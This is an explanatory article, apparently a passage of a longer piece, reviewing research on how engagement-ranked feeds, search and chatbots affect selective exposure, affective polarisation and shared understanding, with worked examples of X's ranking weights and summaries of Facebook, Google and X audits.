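# How recommender systems and chatbots affect selective exposure, polarisation and shared understanding

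## What selective exposure, polarisation and shared understanding mean

Selective exposure is the habit of preferring information that agrees with one's existing views. Psychologists have studied it since the 1950s, and in the past two decades much of the research has turned to software, because many people now get political news through it. A recommender system chooses and orders items for each user, such as the posts in a Facebook or X feed, the next video on YouTube or search results. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes its own answers. Researchers want to know whether either kind of software helps people avoid unwelcome facts, and whether political groups then disagree more, dislike each other more or misjudge each other.

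A recommender system selects things that other people made, while a chatbot composes new text. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, built one search tool of each kind on the same balanced set of 47 documents per topic. The conventional tool listed titles with the first 200 characters of each article, and the user chose which to open. The conversational tool found relevant passages and used a language model, the text-predicting software behind chatbots, to combine them into one reply. A user of the list can see the headlines she skips, but a chatbot user can't see what the reply left out, and she selects mostly through how she words her question. Sharma and colleagues point out that a summary may include points from articles she would never have opened, but that a model that produces the expected answer may also lean towards what she already thinks.

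### From dissonance to filter bubbles

The idea of selective exposure goes back to the American psychologist Leon Festinger's *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Festinger argued that people find it unpleasant to hold two conflicting beliefs and act to reduce the discomfort. A smoker who reads that smoking kills can give up smoking, look for flaws in the study, or stop reading such articles. People are also drawn to information that supports what they already believe.

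Festinger's theory covers two separate behaviours, seeking agreement and avoiding disagreement. A reader might see fifteen headlines, with five friendly to her party, five hostile to it and five unrelated to it. If she opens four friendly headlines, two unrelated ones and two hostile ones, she is seeking agreement but not avoiding disagreement. If she opens friendly and unrelated headlines in equal number and never a hostile one, she is avoiding disagreement. Researchers who count only friendly and hostile clicks will find a tilt towards friendly headlines in both cases and cannot tell which behaviour produced it.

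She might also close the page and watch a cooking video. This kind of news avoidance may have little to do with party. The communication scholar Dolf Zillmann proposed in the 1980s that people choose media partly to manage their moods, and plenty of political news is depressing whichever side it favours. Researchers also disagree about how common the partisan behaviours are. Sharma and colleagues cite some who think selective exposure is rarer than the theory suggests, and others who find that some people seek out opposing views.

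The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought the term "echo chamber" into the debate about the internet with *Republic.com* (2001). Sunstein worried that people who can filter everything they read may choose news that never contradicts them, and that groups that hear only their own side tend to move towards more extreme positions. Ten years later the activist Eli Pariser, who coined the term "filter bubble", argued that personalised search results and feeds could narrow what people see without their choosing it or noticing.

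An echo chamber is any setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber created by software that personalises what each user sees. Someone who follows only accounts from their own party is in an echo chamber even on a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from followed accounts first. A person who follows both parties evenly is in a filter bubble if the feed ranks the other party's posts so low that they rarely see them. Those posts are cross-cutting content, meaning content from or favourable to the side the user does not support. Switching off the ranking would bring such content back into the second person's feed but would not add any to the first person's.

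### Disagreement and dislike

Issue polarisation is the distance between groups in their opinions on policy. Baldassarri and Park give an example in *Was There a Culture War?*, using the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters. In 1972, 39 per cent of Democrats and 20 per cent of Republicans thought the government should see to it that everyone has a job and a good standard of living. By 2012 the figures were 47 and 13 per cent, so the distance had grown from 19 to 34 percentage points. Support among the public as a whole was about 32 per cent in both 1972 and 2016, but people's party and opinions had come to match more often, which political scientists call sorting.

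Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other. It can grow even when the parties' policy views move closer together. Something close to this has happened on moral questions in the United States. Baldassarri and Park found that both parties became more progressive on gay rights, gender roles and the legalisation of marijuana. Democrats moved first, which widened the gap between their views, and Republicans later caught up on some of these issues, which narrowed it again. Mutual dislike grew throughout this period.

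Moral issues are a favourable selection, though. Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026), in *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, took 14 policy questions on moral, economic and racial matters and ignored party labels. They used an algorithm to split respondents into two groups, making opinions within each as similar as possible, then measured the distance between the groups' average positions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance hardly changed from 1988 to 2008, rose until 2020 and dipped slightly by 2024, with an overall increase from 0.22 to 0.36. A rival estimate in Stanford CDDRL's *Polarization in the United States Reconsidered* groups people by their underlying values and shows no increase since the early 1980s. The two measures use different questions and may both be accurate for what they measure. Neither shows the long rise found in surveys of partisan dislike.

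*I Disrespectfully Agree* (Mason, 2015) treats party as a social identity, more like supporting a team than weighing up a manifesto. In earlier laboratory experiments, people assigned at random to meaningless groups still rated their own group as better. Mason argues that this bias grows stronger with sorting, when people's party and ideological identities line up. A Democrat who calls herself liberal lacks the tie to the other side that a Democrat who calls herself conservative has, and she can become more biased and angrier without her policy views becoming more extreme. In a comparison on the LSE blog (LSE, 2015), people matched on demographics and issue positions differed considerably in bias and anger depending on how well these identities lined up. The comparison rules out policy disagreement as the whole explanation, but matching is weaker evidence than an experiment because angrier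 people may line up their identities for reasons the survey did not record.

### Two degrees on the feeling thermometer

Surveys usually measure affective polarisation with a "feeling thermometer", which asks people to rate each party, or its members, from 0 (very cold or unfavourable) to 100 (very warm or favourable), with 50 as neutral. If a respondent gives her own party 75 and the other party 25, the gap is 50 degrees. The gap falls to 48 if she warms to the other party by 2 degrees, but also if she cools towards her own party by 2 degrees, so a smaller gap does not necessarily mean that she likes the other party more.

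She is close to the American average. According to the University of Arizona's analysis of the election studies, partisans in 2024 rated their own party at 70.1 degrees and the other at 20.6, a gap of 49.5. In 1978 the ratings were 70.7 and 48.0. The gap grew almost entirely because partisans rated the other party lower.

Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, put the gap somewhat higher, at 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020. They leave out "leaners", people who name a party only when an interviewer presses them. A straight line fitted to their US survey results rises by 5.6 degrees a decade, or roughly 0.6 a year, so a 2-degree drop would reverse more than three years of the increase.

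The same 2 degrees looks tiny in standard deviations. A standard deviation (SD) is the typical spread of a measure across people, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales. In 1978 some partisans barely preferred their own side, while others rated the two sides 60 or 70 degrees apart. The SD of the gap was 26.7 degrees, so 2 degrees is 0.07 SD. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve, and we pick one person at random from a group that has shifted by this much and one from a group that has not. The person from the shifted group would be the warmer of the two about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

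Both descriptions are correct. The US average moves by only about 0.02 SD a year, so a small effect can equal many years of change. Even the whole rise from 1978 to 2020, which people regard as a transformation of American politics, was 1.08 SD.

"Years of polarisation" is an imprecise unit for other reasons too. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reduced hostile political posts in people's X feeds for a week and found that warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees. They equate this to three years, which implies a trend of 0.7 degrees a year. If the trend were 0.6 degrees a year, the same effect would equal three and a half years. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. At 0.7 degrees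 a year, that is anything from under three months to nearly six years.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall of 1.5 degrees, or about two and a half years of polarisation, in the gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party. Participants had also cooled towards their own party, which narrows that gap. The paper's other headline figure, 0.027 SD, is for a broader index that includes questions about having friends in each party, so it is not the 1.5 degrees in another unit. Expressing the change in years of polarisation also doesn't work in every country. Boxell and colleagues found that affective polarisation fell in six of the twelve countries they studied. In Germany, the gap shrank by 3.7 degrees a decade, so a "year of polarisation" there would mean a decrease.

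The ratings also may not express real feeling. The political scientist Fiorina compares respondents to rival sports fans who would cheerfully give each other's supporters a zero. Because their answers have no consequences, people may use them to cheer for their team. Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* reports that people who fill in the survey themselves rate the other party 6 to 8 degrees lower than people who face an interviewer, a difference three or four times the size of the effects above. This difference can distort a long-run trend if the survey changes its method, but it matters much less in an experiment where every participant answers in the same way.

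### Shared understanding

Shared understanding means agreement on basic facts, together with accurate beliefs about what the other group thinks and accepts. People can have one without the other. For example, two neighbours may both know last month's unemployment rate, while each wrongly believes that the other's party would welcome political violence. To use invented numbers, if 10 per cent of a party's voters would accept violence and their opponents guess 40 per cent, the opponents overestimate by 30 percentage points. A mistaken belief about what others do or consider acceptable is called a norm misperception. According to Young and colleagues, research consistently finds that members of political groups also overestimate how far apart their opinions on policy are.

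To test knowledge of facts, Stray and colleagues showed participants five recent political headlines, two of which they had altered to be false, and asked which events had happened. To test beliefs about the other side, they asked participants to predict how an average opponent would answer a question on whether violence is justified. Dislike fell slightly over the study, but the researchers detected no change in news knowledge or in beliefs about opponents' support for violence. A feed may therefore reduce dislike slightly without improving either part of shared understanding.

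### What an audit and an experiment can each show

An audit tests the software. The auditor might create two new accounts that differ only in the politicians they follow and record the next thousand recommendations, or ask a chatbot the same question while posing first as a Democrat and then as a Republican. Because the auditor controls the inputs, a consistent difference in the outputs must come from the system. An audit cannot show whether real people read the material, believe it or feel differently afterwards, and a scripted account does not click the way a person does.

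A randomised field experiment tests an effect on people in everyday life. Stray and colleagues recruited thousands of Americans to install a browser extension that could reorder their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds, and randomly assigned each person to one of five new rankings or to the platform's own. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, temperament, party and everything else, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the ranking caused the difference. A survey comparing heavy and light users cannot establish cause in this way, because angry people may simply spend more time online.

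Volunteers are not typical users, however, and many dropped out. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and 3,739 answered the final survey, although the researchers found no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The extension also did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. It changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, on platforms that otherwise stayed the same. If a company changed the ranking for everyone, users would share different posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write different ones. Stray and colleagues expect this would increase the benefit, but they could not measure it with their design.

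## How engagement-based feeds choose what to show

An engagement-based feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to click on, watch, like, reply to or share them. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube all rank posts roughly this way. X (called Twitter until July 2023) is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code, so outsiders know the most about how its feed works.

### From 1,700 posts to one feed

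A user who opens For You, X's default feed, has time for perhaps thirty of the millions of posts that people wrote that day. The software first gathers about 1,700 candidates, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), who traced the feed through the code that X released in September 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows. The software picks the rest from strangers' posts, using models of her interests and past interactions. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that she has already seen.

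A machine-learning model then predicts what she would do with each remaining post. The 2025 version makes 15 predictions per post, including the probability that she will like, reply to or repost it. The software combines these into a score and adjusts it, for instance by lowering it for posts from strangers. It can also filter out posts that another model has labelled as spam or violent. The rest appear in order of score, with advertisements and suggested accounts in between.

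The combining step is a weighted sum:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The model learns the probabilities from users' past behaviour. The company sets the weights, which determine how much a reply counts compared with a like. According to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, the weights Twitter published in 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

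Suppose the candidates include a friend's holiday photo, and the model gives our user a 10 per cent chance of liking it and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying. Counting only those two actions, the photo scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.005, or about 0.12. She has a 2 per cent chance of liking another candidate, a politician's post that would infuriate her, and a 4 per cent chance of replying to it, so it scores 0.5 × 0.02 + 13.5 × 0.04, or 0.55. The politician's post ranks well above the photo, although she is five times as likely to like the photo. A reply adds the same amount to the score whether it is congratulatory or insulting.

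This result depends on the probabilities, which are invented. A reply has 27 times the weight of a like, but people reply much less often than they like, so replies don't have 27 times as much influence on the feed. If the model predicted that every post was 27 times as likely to get a like as a reply, the two actions would contribute equally. The enraging post ranks higher because, unlike most posts, it is more likely to get a reply than a like.

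### What X's code releases changed

The code Twitter published in 2023 did not include its weights for replies, reposts and likes. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explained that Twitter adjusted the weights often, stored them separately and had to publish them in a separate file. Twitter had already revised that file once by the time he wrote. An early reading by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, gave a reply the same weight as 27 reposts, but in the revised file a reply equals 13.5 reposts, or 27 likes. Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data behind them, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. Without those, nobody outside the company could run a post through the system to find out why it reached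 a particular person.

In January 2026 X published the code for a rewritten system. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the system uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok-1 language model. It still uses a weighted combination of predicted engagement, according to the description X supplied with the code in May 2026. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

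X filled part of the gap in August 2026. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which quotes a TechCrunch report, says the new release included the weights and let outsiders run some of the ranking software. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of this code, finds about sixty predictions per post. A like still has a weight of 0.5, but a reply now has 5. With the same invented probabilities, the holiday photo scores 0.075 and the politician's post 0.21, so the enraging post now scores a little under three times as high, down from almost five times.

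Two further rules narrow the lead. When two people follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. Posts from accounts the user does not follow lose 25 per cent of their score. If the photo comes from a mutual follower and the user does not follow the politician, the photo scores 0.15 and the politician's post scores 0.16. But an enraging post from a mutual follower would score 0.81.

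Some weights are negative. The largest that JOPR discusses is -234, which applies to the predicted probability that the user will report the post. A 0.1 per cent chance of a report would take 0.234 off the politician's post's score of 0.21 and send it to the bottom of the feed. Under these weights, an enraging post does well only if it makes people want to argue but hardly ever makes them want to report it.

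In a statement that appears in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", meaning posts designed to anger people. Bier also said that a "15x boost" for friends' posts had since cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. According to JOPR's reading of the code, the boost adds 15 to a weight of 5, which multiplies the weight by four, not 15. Bier did not say how X had measured ragebait, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The admission about replies is more useful, because Bier had run the product and had little reason to invent it.

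### What an audit of the code could establish

Bekavac and Mayer's November 2026 audit covers the 2025 release, which has roughly 615,000 lines of code. They started from the code that assembles the finished feed and traced each decision back to its source, ignoring old code that is no longer used. In the code still in use, they found 13 places where decisions depended on material missing from the release, including the ranking model itself and the definitions of the labels that Grok attaches to posts. All 30 ranking weights were set to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero, so X must have supplied the real weights from elsewhere.

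The audit could establish that certain mechanisms existed. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by four for people who followed them and by two for everyone else. By 2025, those multipliers had been removed or were in code that no longer ran, but the ranking model still received each author's subscriber status as an input. The 2025 code also included a field for Grok to label each post's political inclination as left, right or neutral. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the released ranking code that used it.

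Bekavac and Mayer could not tell how much a subscription still helped, which kinds of engagement X rewarded most, or whether the Grok labels were switched on. The weights published in August 2026 show which kinds of engagement count most in the later system, which they did not examine. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the published code.

### Why platforms rank by engagement

Most social media companies earn their money from advertising, and people who stay longer see more advertisements. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* that this makes it hard for a company to adopt a ranking that people prefer on reflection if it reduces the time they spend on the platform.

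Engagement is also easy to measure. In Stanford Report's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage*, the researcher Ziv Epstein gives this as the reason feeds rely on it. Users click and pause without being asked, but few answer a survey about whether a post was worth their time. With so few answers, a model has trouble predicting how other users would answer. A company can also show two versions of a feed to random groups of users and count which group comes back more often.

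Platforms also have a commercial reason to look beyond clicks, because people who leave a platform no longer see its advertisements. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on ranking at seven large platforms agreed that many companies already predict users' survey answers and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can help to keep users. Engagement is still the main factor in ranking.

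Facebook's experience shows that a company can go wrong even when it is prepared for people to spend less time on its product. In January 2018 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. Internal documents copied by the former employee Frances Haugen, and reported on by the Wall Street Journal in September 2021, show how the company scored interactions to pursue this aim. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. The documents also suggest a less noble motive, as comments and reshares had been falling during 2017 and staff wanted to reverse the decline.

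A substantial comment earned 30 points whether it was a kind word to a cousin or part of an angry argument about immigration. Facebook's own data scientists warned that reshared material contained an unusual amount of misinformation, abuse and violence, and political parties in Europe told the company that they had begun to post more attacks because attacks now spread further. Staff proposed giving less weight to posts that the model predicted people would reshare in long chains. The company did this for political and health content, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the target that Facebook had adopted for the sake of its users.

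The Washington Post reported from the same documents that Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" emoji to zero in September 2020. Staff found that people then saw less misinformation and disturbing content but were no less active on the platform. Outsiders cannot check the methods, because these are leaked accounts of internal tests, but they suggest that at least one weight was causing harm without benefiting the company.

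### Impulse and considered choice

Ranking by engagement rests on the assumption that people want more of whatever they respond to. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan dispute this in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They model a user who has one set of preferences when she acts on impulse and another when she weighs the next post against other uses of her time. They also assume, generously, that the platform cares only about her wellbeing, but that it can observe only her behaviour.

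If a user meant to stay for ten minutes and stayed for forty, the posts may have been better than she expected, or each may have been just tempting enough to lead her to the next. The platform's record of her visit is the same in both cases. In one model of this problem, some changes to a feed raise both engagement and wellbeing, while others raise engagement but leave the user worse off. Engagement can even rise steadily until she decides the app is a waste of time and deletes it. This can happen even when the company isn't greedy, so changing how platforms earn money would not be enough to solve the problem.

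Pausing over a post while scrolling is less deliberate than sharing it. Narayanan was pleased that Twitter's 2023 formula apparently ignored predicted pauses, because people stare at things they would never choose to share. X's August 2026 code does count them. JOPR gives a weight of 0.004 for each second the user is predicted to spend on a post. If the model's output is in plain seconds, a predicted 30 seconds adds 0.12 to the post's score, which is more than the holiday photo earned from its likes and replies together.

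Defenders of these feeds reply that people choose them. X users can switch with one tap from the ranked feed, For You, to a chronological one, Following. In Twitter's own randomised tests, people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment in which moving users to the ranked feed increased their engagement and shifted their political opinions towards conservative positions. Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, because people can tell a researcher they prefer serious news without having to read it.

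Survey answers can also mix what people want for themselves with what they think would be good for everyone. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished clearly between posts that draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed should favour, but their judgements partly reflected concern about what other people ought to see. They also judged the balance and variety of the feed as a whole, which a question about a single post cannot measure.

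The dispute is about what extra time on the platform means, so showing that people spend more time there does not settle it. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* reports a 2023 experiment that compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with recommendations based on what they ideally wanted to read. People were more likely to follow recommendations based on their actual preferences, and enjoyed the reading more. When recommendations were based on their ideal preferences, they felt their time was better spent and were more willing to pay for the service and use it again. This willingness is still a stated intention, but it concerns users' own money and time, so it is less likely to reflect a wish to sound public-spirited.

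The argument that users choose ranked feeds is strongest as a defence of having some ranking, because without it someone who follows a thousand accounts would miss most of what matters to her. It is a much weaker defence of how a particular feed ranks posts. Users can choose between For You and Following, but nobody has ever offered them a choice between a reply weight of 5 and one of 13.5.

### Three audits of the feed itself

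Researchers cannot determine from code and weights how much hostile material reaches people, so they have also recorded what X displays. The data for the three audits here are from 2023 and 2024, before X introduced the Grok-based ranker and lowered the reply weight, so the figures describe the feed at that time.

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed and the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, without having seen them in the feed. They said what each post expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

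The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24 SD. Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 SD. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, a language model, judged the posts instead of the participants, so the differences do not come only from partisans reading hostility into the posts. Participants' feelings were measured moments after they read each post and may not last. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

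Participants said they liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06 SD, which gives some support to the view that people choose these feeds because they prefer them. But they liked the ranked political posts less, by 0.18 SD. The formula therefore seems to have matched their preferences tolerably well on topics like sport or jokes but badly on politics, where anger produces many of the replies.

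*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feed with what people care about more generally. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American X users to rate the importance of 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements then identified the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers used the Following feed as the record of available posts and examined which of them the For You feed was more likely to pick.

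The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the values in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and 0 if the lists are unrelated. People's own values had a moderate positive correlation with those of the accounts they followed (0.30), but a weak negative correlation with those the ranking favoured (−0.15). The correlation with the ranking was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so there was almost no relationship for Republicans in either study. The ranking promoted posts about tradition, security and following rules, and demoted posts about caring and concern for everyone, which may partly explain the party difference.

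Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies cause the mismatch. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies were almost unrelated to people's values, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. If Democrats reply to posts that offend them, and the ranking responds to each reply by showing them more such posts, they can end up seeing and replying to even more of them. Stanford Report's summary, that users engage more with content they disagree with, overstates the findings, because it is untrue of likes and reposts. The evidence about replies is also limited. The researchers had 961 engagements from 149 people, and if the figure of 6.8 per cent for replies refers to that set, only about 65 were replies.

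The third audit used AI agents instead of human participants. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) set up 1,120 new X accounts and had the language model GPT-4o operate them for 24 days, starting on the day of the US presidential election, 5 November 2024. They wrote 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. Every account browsed the For You and Following feeds four times a day each. For each post, the model decided in character whether to like it, follow its author, open the replies or move on.

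Posts that an automatic classifier labelled toxic made up 3.9 per cent of the Following feed and about 5.4 per cent of For You. That is an increase of 39.2 per cent, or about three more toxic posts in every two hundred. Posts that set groups against each other made up 14 per cent of the Following feed and were 32.3 per cent more common in For You.

The average combines very different results for left and right. Accounts with left-leaning personas saw 80.3 per cent more toxic posts in For You than in Following, while those with right-leaning personas saw no significant change. Epstein and colleagues found a similar party difference, but their explanation cannot fully account for this one, because the agents never replied to anything. The ranking model may have predicted replies from them because similar users had replied, or toxic posts aimed at the left may have been popular that month. Morosini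 and colleagues cannot separate these possibilities. Their figures also combine the effect of ranking with the effect of a wider pool of posts, because For You includes posts from accounts the user does not follow and Following does not. The study also took place during an election and its aftermath, which was an unusual period, and X may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

### More of the other side

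A formula that rewards replies can work against a filter bubble, since people often want to answer their opponents' posts. For left-leaning accounts, Morosini and colleagues found 22.3 per cent more right-leaning content in the ranked For You feed than in Following, and no significant difference in left-leaning content.

Right-leaning accounts were much closer to being in a filter bubble, seeing 24.5 per cent more right-leaning content and 17 per cent less left-leaning content. Right-leaning posts gained by about the same amount in both groups, so the feed seems to have promoted them regardless of the reader's leaning.

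Milli and colleagues found that users would choose to see less from the other political side than engagement ranking showed them. They took the roughly twenty posts each participant had rated and built a new feed from the ten the person most wanted to see. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It contained about as much hostility towards the other side as the ranked feed did. A larger pool might have included some civil posts from opponents, but about half the posts in this one came from the engagement-ranked feed.

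## How much one-sided exposure comes from users and how much from algorithms

A liberal Facebook user may never read conservative news because none of her friends share it, because the ranking puts it further down than she scrolls, or because she sees it and doesn't click. Researchers try to separate these explanations by measuring the proportion of political news that is cross-cutting (from the other political side) at four stages: what people share anywhere on the platform, what the user's own friends share, what appears on her screen and what she opens. If the proportion is lower at one stage than at the one before, that stage narrowed what she reads.

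### Four steps on Facebook in 2014

In *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015), three Facebook researchers followed 226,000 news stories through the feeds of 10.1 million Americans who had stated a political leaning on their profiles. The data covered July 2014 to January 2015 and included only "hard" news, such as politics and world affairs, not sport, entertainment or travel. The researchers scored each story by the average leaning of the people who shared it, so a story shared mostly by conservatives counted as conservative regardless of what the story said.

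Facebook's summary, *Exposure to Diverse Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015), gives the percentage of hard news that was cross-cutting at each step.

| Step | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by random Facebook users | 45 | 40 |
| Shared by the user's friends | 23 | 34 |
| Appeared in the user's feed | 22 | 33 |
| Clicked | 20 | 29 |

In the paper, both figures for friends are one point higher. With either set of figures, friends made by far the largest difference for liberals and a smaller one for conservatives. Ranking lowered the figure by a point or two in each group, and clicking lowered it by two points for liberals and four for conservatives.

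Ranking removed a great deal of news, but it removed stories from both sides at nearly the same rate. Friends shared hard news with these users about 3.8 billion times, but it appeared on screen only 903 million times, so roughly three stories in four never appeared. What appears also depends on how often a user visits and how far she scrolls, so ranking is not the only cause.

Bakshy and colleagues concluded that individual choices did more than algorithms to limit exposure to opposing views, but their figures support this better for conservatives than for liberals. Ranking made conservatives 5 per cent less likely to be shown a story that opposed their views than one that matched them, and they were 17 per cent less likely to click on the opposing story when shown it. For liberals, the figures were 8 per cent for ranking and 6 per cent for clicking. The conclusion holds for both groups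 only if having like-minded friends counts as a choice.

People rarely choose their Facebook friends for their politics, since most of these friendships come from school, family and work. Facebook also suggests friends. Messing, who had since left the company, acknowledged in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (Messing, 2023) that the 2015 conclusion had ignored the possible influence of those suggestions.

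Critics also objected to the sample. According to the researchers' follow-up post, *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), only a quarter of active American adults on Facebook stated an identifiable leaning. These users were more often men and logged in on more days than others. Within the sample, people with weaker leanings had more cross-cutting news at every step, so the figures probably overstate how one-sided the average user's feed was.

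All three researchers worked for Facebook, which also funded the study. They reported that the company placed no restrictions on the study beyond its data policy and ethics review. They released their code and aggregate data, so outsiders could repeat much of the analysis but could not use the individual records to investigate other questions.

### Counting by website or by article

Eight years later, a much larger study seemed to show that ranking played a bigger role. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users during the 2020 election. They measured ideological segregation on a scale from 0, where liberals and conservatives all visit the same outlets, to 1, where they have no outlets in common. Segregation was higher in the news people saw than in the news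 they could have seen, and highest in the news they engaged with. The researchers also found a substantial group of sources with an exclusively conservative audience, but no equivalent group on the liberal side. Most of the stories that Meta's fact-checkers had identified as misinformation came from these conservative sources.

Messing disputed the finding about ranking in a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023, with a response by González-Bailón and Lazer). Segregation clearly rises after ranking when researchers count by website, but when they count by article, it hardly changes for users as a whole.

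For example, suppose a liberal's friends share five stories from a liberal newspaper and five liberal YouTube videos, while a conservative's friends share five stories from a conservative newspaper and five conservative YouTube videos. The two users are completely segregated by article but only partly by website, because half of what each receives comes from YouTube. If the ranking then drops the YouTube links for both, segregation by website becomes complete, although neither user has lost any item from the other side. Messing suspects that posts linking to mixed sites such as YouTube did worse in Facebook's ranking, which would produce this pattern.

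González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the overall figure combines two opposite effects. Ranking increased segregation in posts from friends and Pages (the public profiles of outlets and organisations) and greatly reduced it in posts in Facebook groups. Messing accepts that both differences exist but thinks the increase is slight. A single number for the effect of "the algorithm" is not much use here, because the effect depended on where a post came from.

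Lazer told Northeastern Global News that Pages and groups drove much of the segregation, more than what users shared with each other (*Democrats and Republicans consume very different news content on Facebook, researcher says*). Much of the explanation therefore lies in the step before ranking. But Facebook recommends Pages and groups as well as friends, and neither the 2015 study nor the 2023 one measured the effects of those recommendations.

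Results from the 2020 election may not apply to ordinary years. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) points out that Facebook made emergency "break-glass" changes to its feed that year, and that platforms rarely disclose such changes in full.

### What Google showed and what people opened

Search gives users more control than a feed because they write the query. For *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), Robertson, Green and colleagues asked several hundred Americans to install a browser extension during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The extension recorded the results Google showed them, the results they followed and the other sites they visited. The researchers scored news sites from −1, if only Democrats shared them on Twitter, to 1, if only Republicans did.

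In 2020 the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat were 0.037 apart in the Google results they saw, 0.096 apart in the results they followed and 0.134 apart in all their browsing. The smallest gap is roughly the distance between the Washington Post and the New York Times, and the largest is roughly that between Fox News and Breitbart. The gaps were wider in 2018 but in the same order. Age, other personal characteristics and the wording of queries largely explained the small differences in what Google showed.

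This is good evidence against a filter bubble on Google in those years, but weaker evidence that users' choices explain all of the remaining gap, because "all their browsing" includes visits that began with a link in a Facebook feed. Strong Republicans followed more right-leaning results than independents did, even after the researchers accounted for their queries, but strong Democrats did not differ reliably from independents.

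Search may even give news sites more politically mixed audiences. *Search engine effects on news consumption* (2022) placed participants on a political scale from 0 to 10 and measured how widely each news site's visitors were spread along it. Visitors who arrived through Google were more varied (average variance 3.59) than those who came by other routes (2.92), but this doesn't mean that any one reader saw both sides. These studies also examined lists of links, not chatbots' written answers.

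### Recommended videos on YouTube

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned that YouTube led viewers to increasingly extreme videos, which critics call a rabbit hole. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70 per cent of the time people spend watching, but people might have watched some of those videos anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended winter hat. If she would otherwise have searched for a hat, the recommendation saved her some typing but did not cause her visit to the hat's page.

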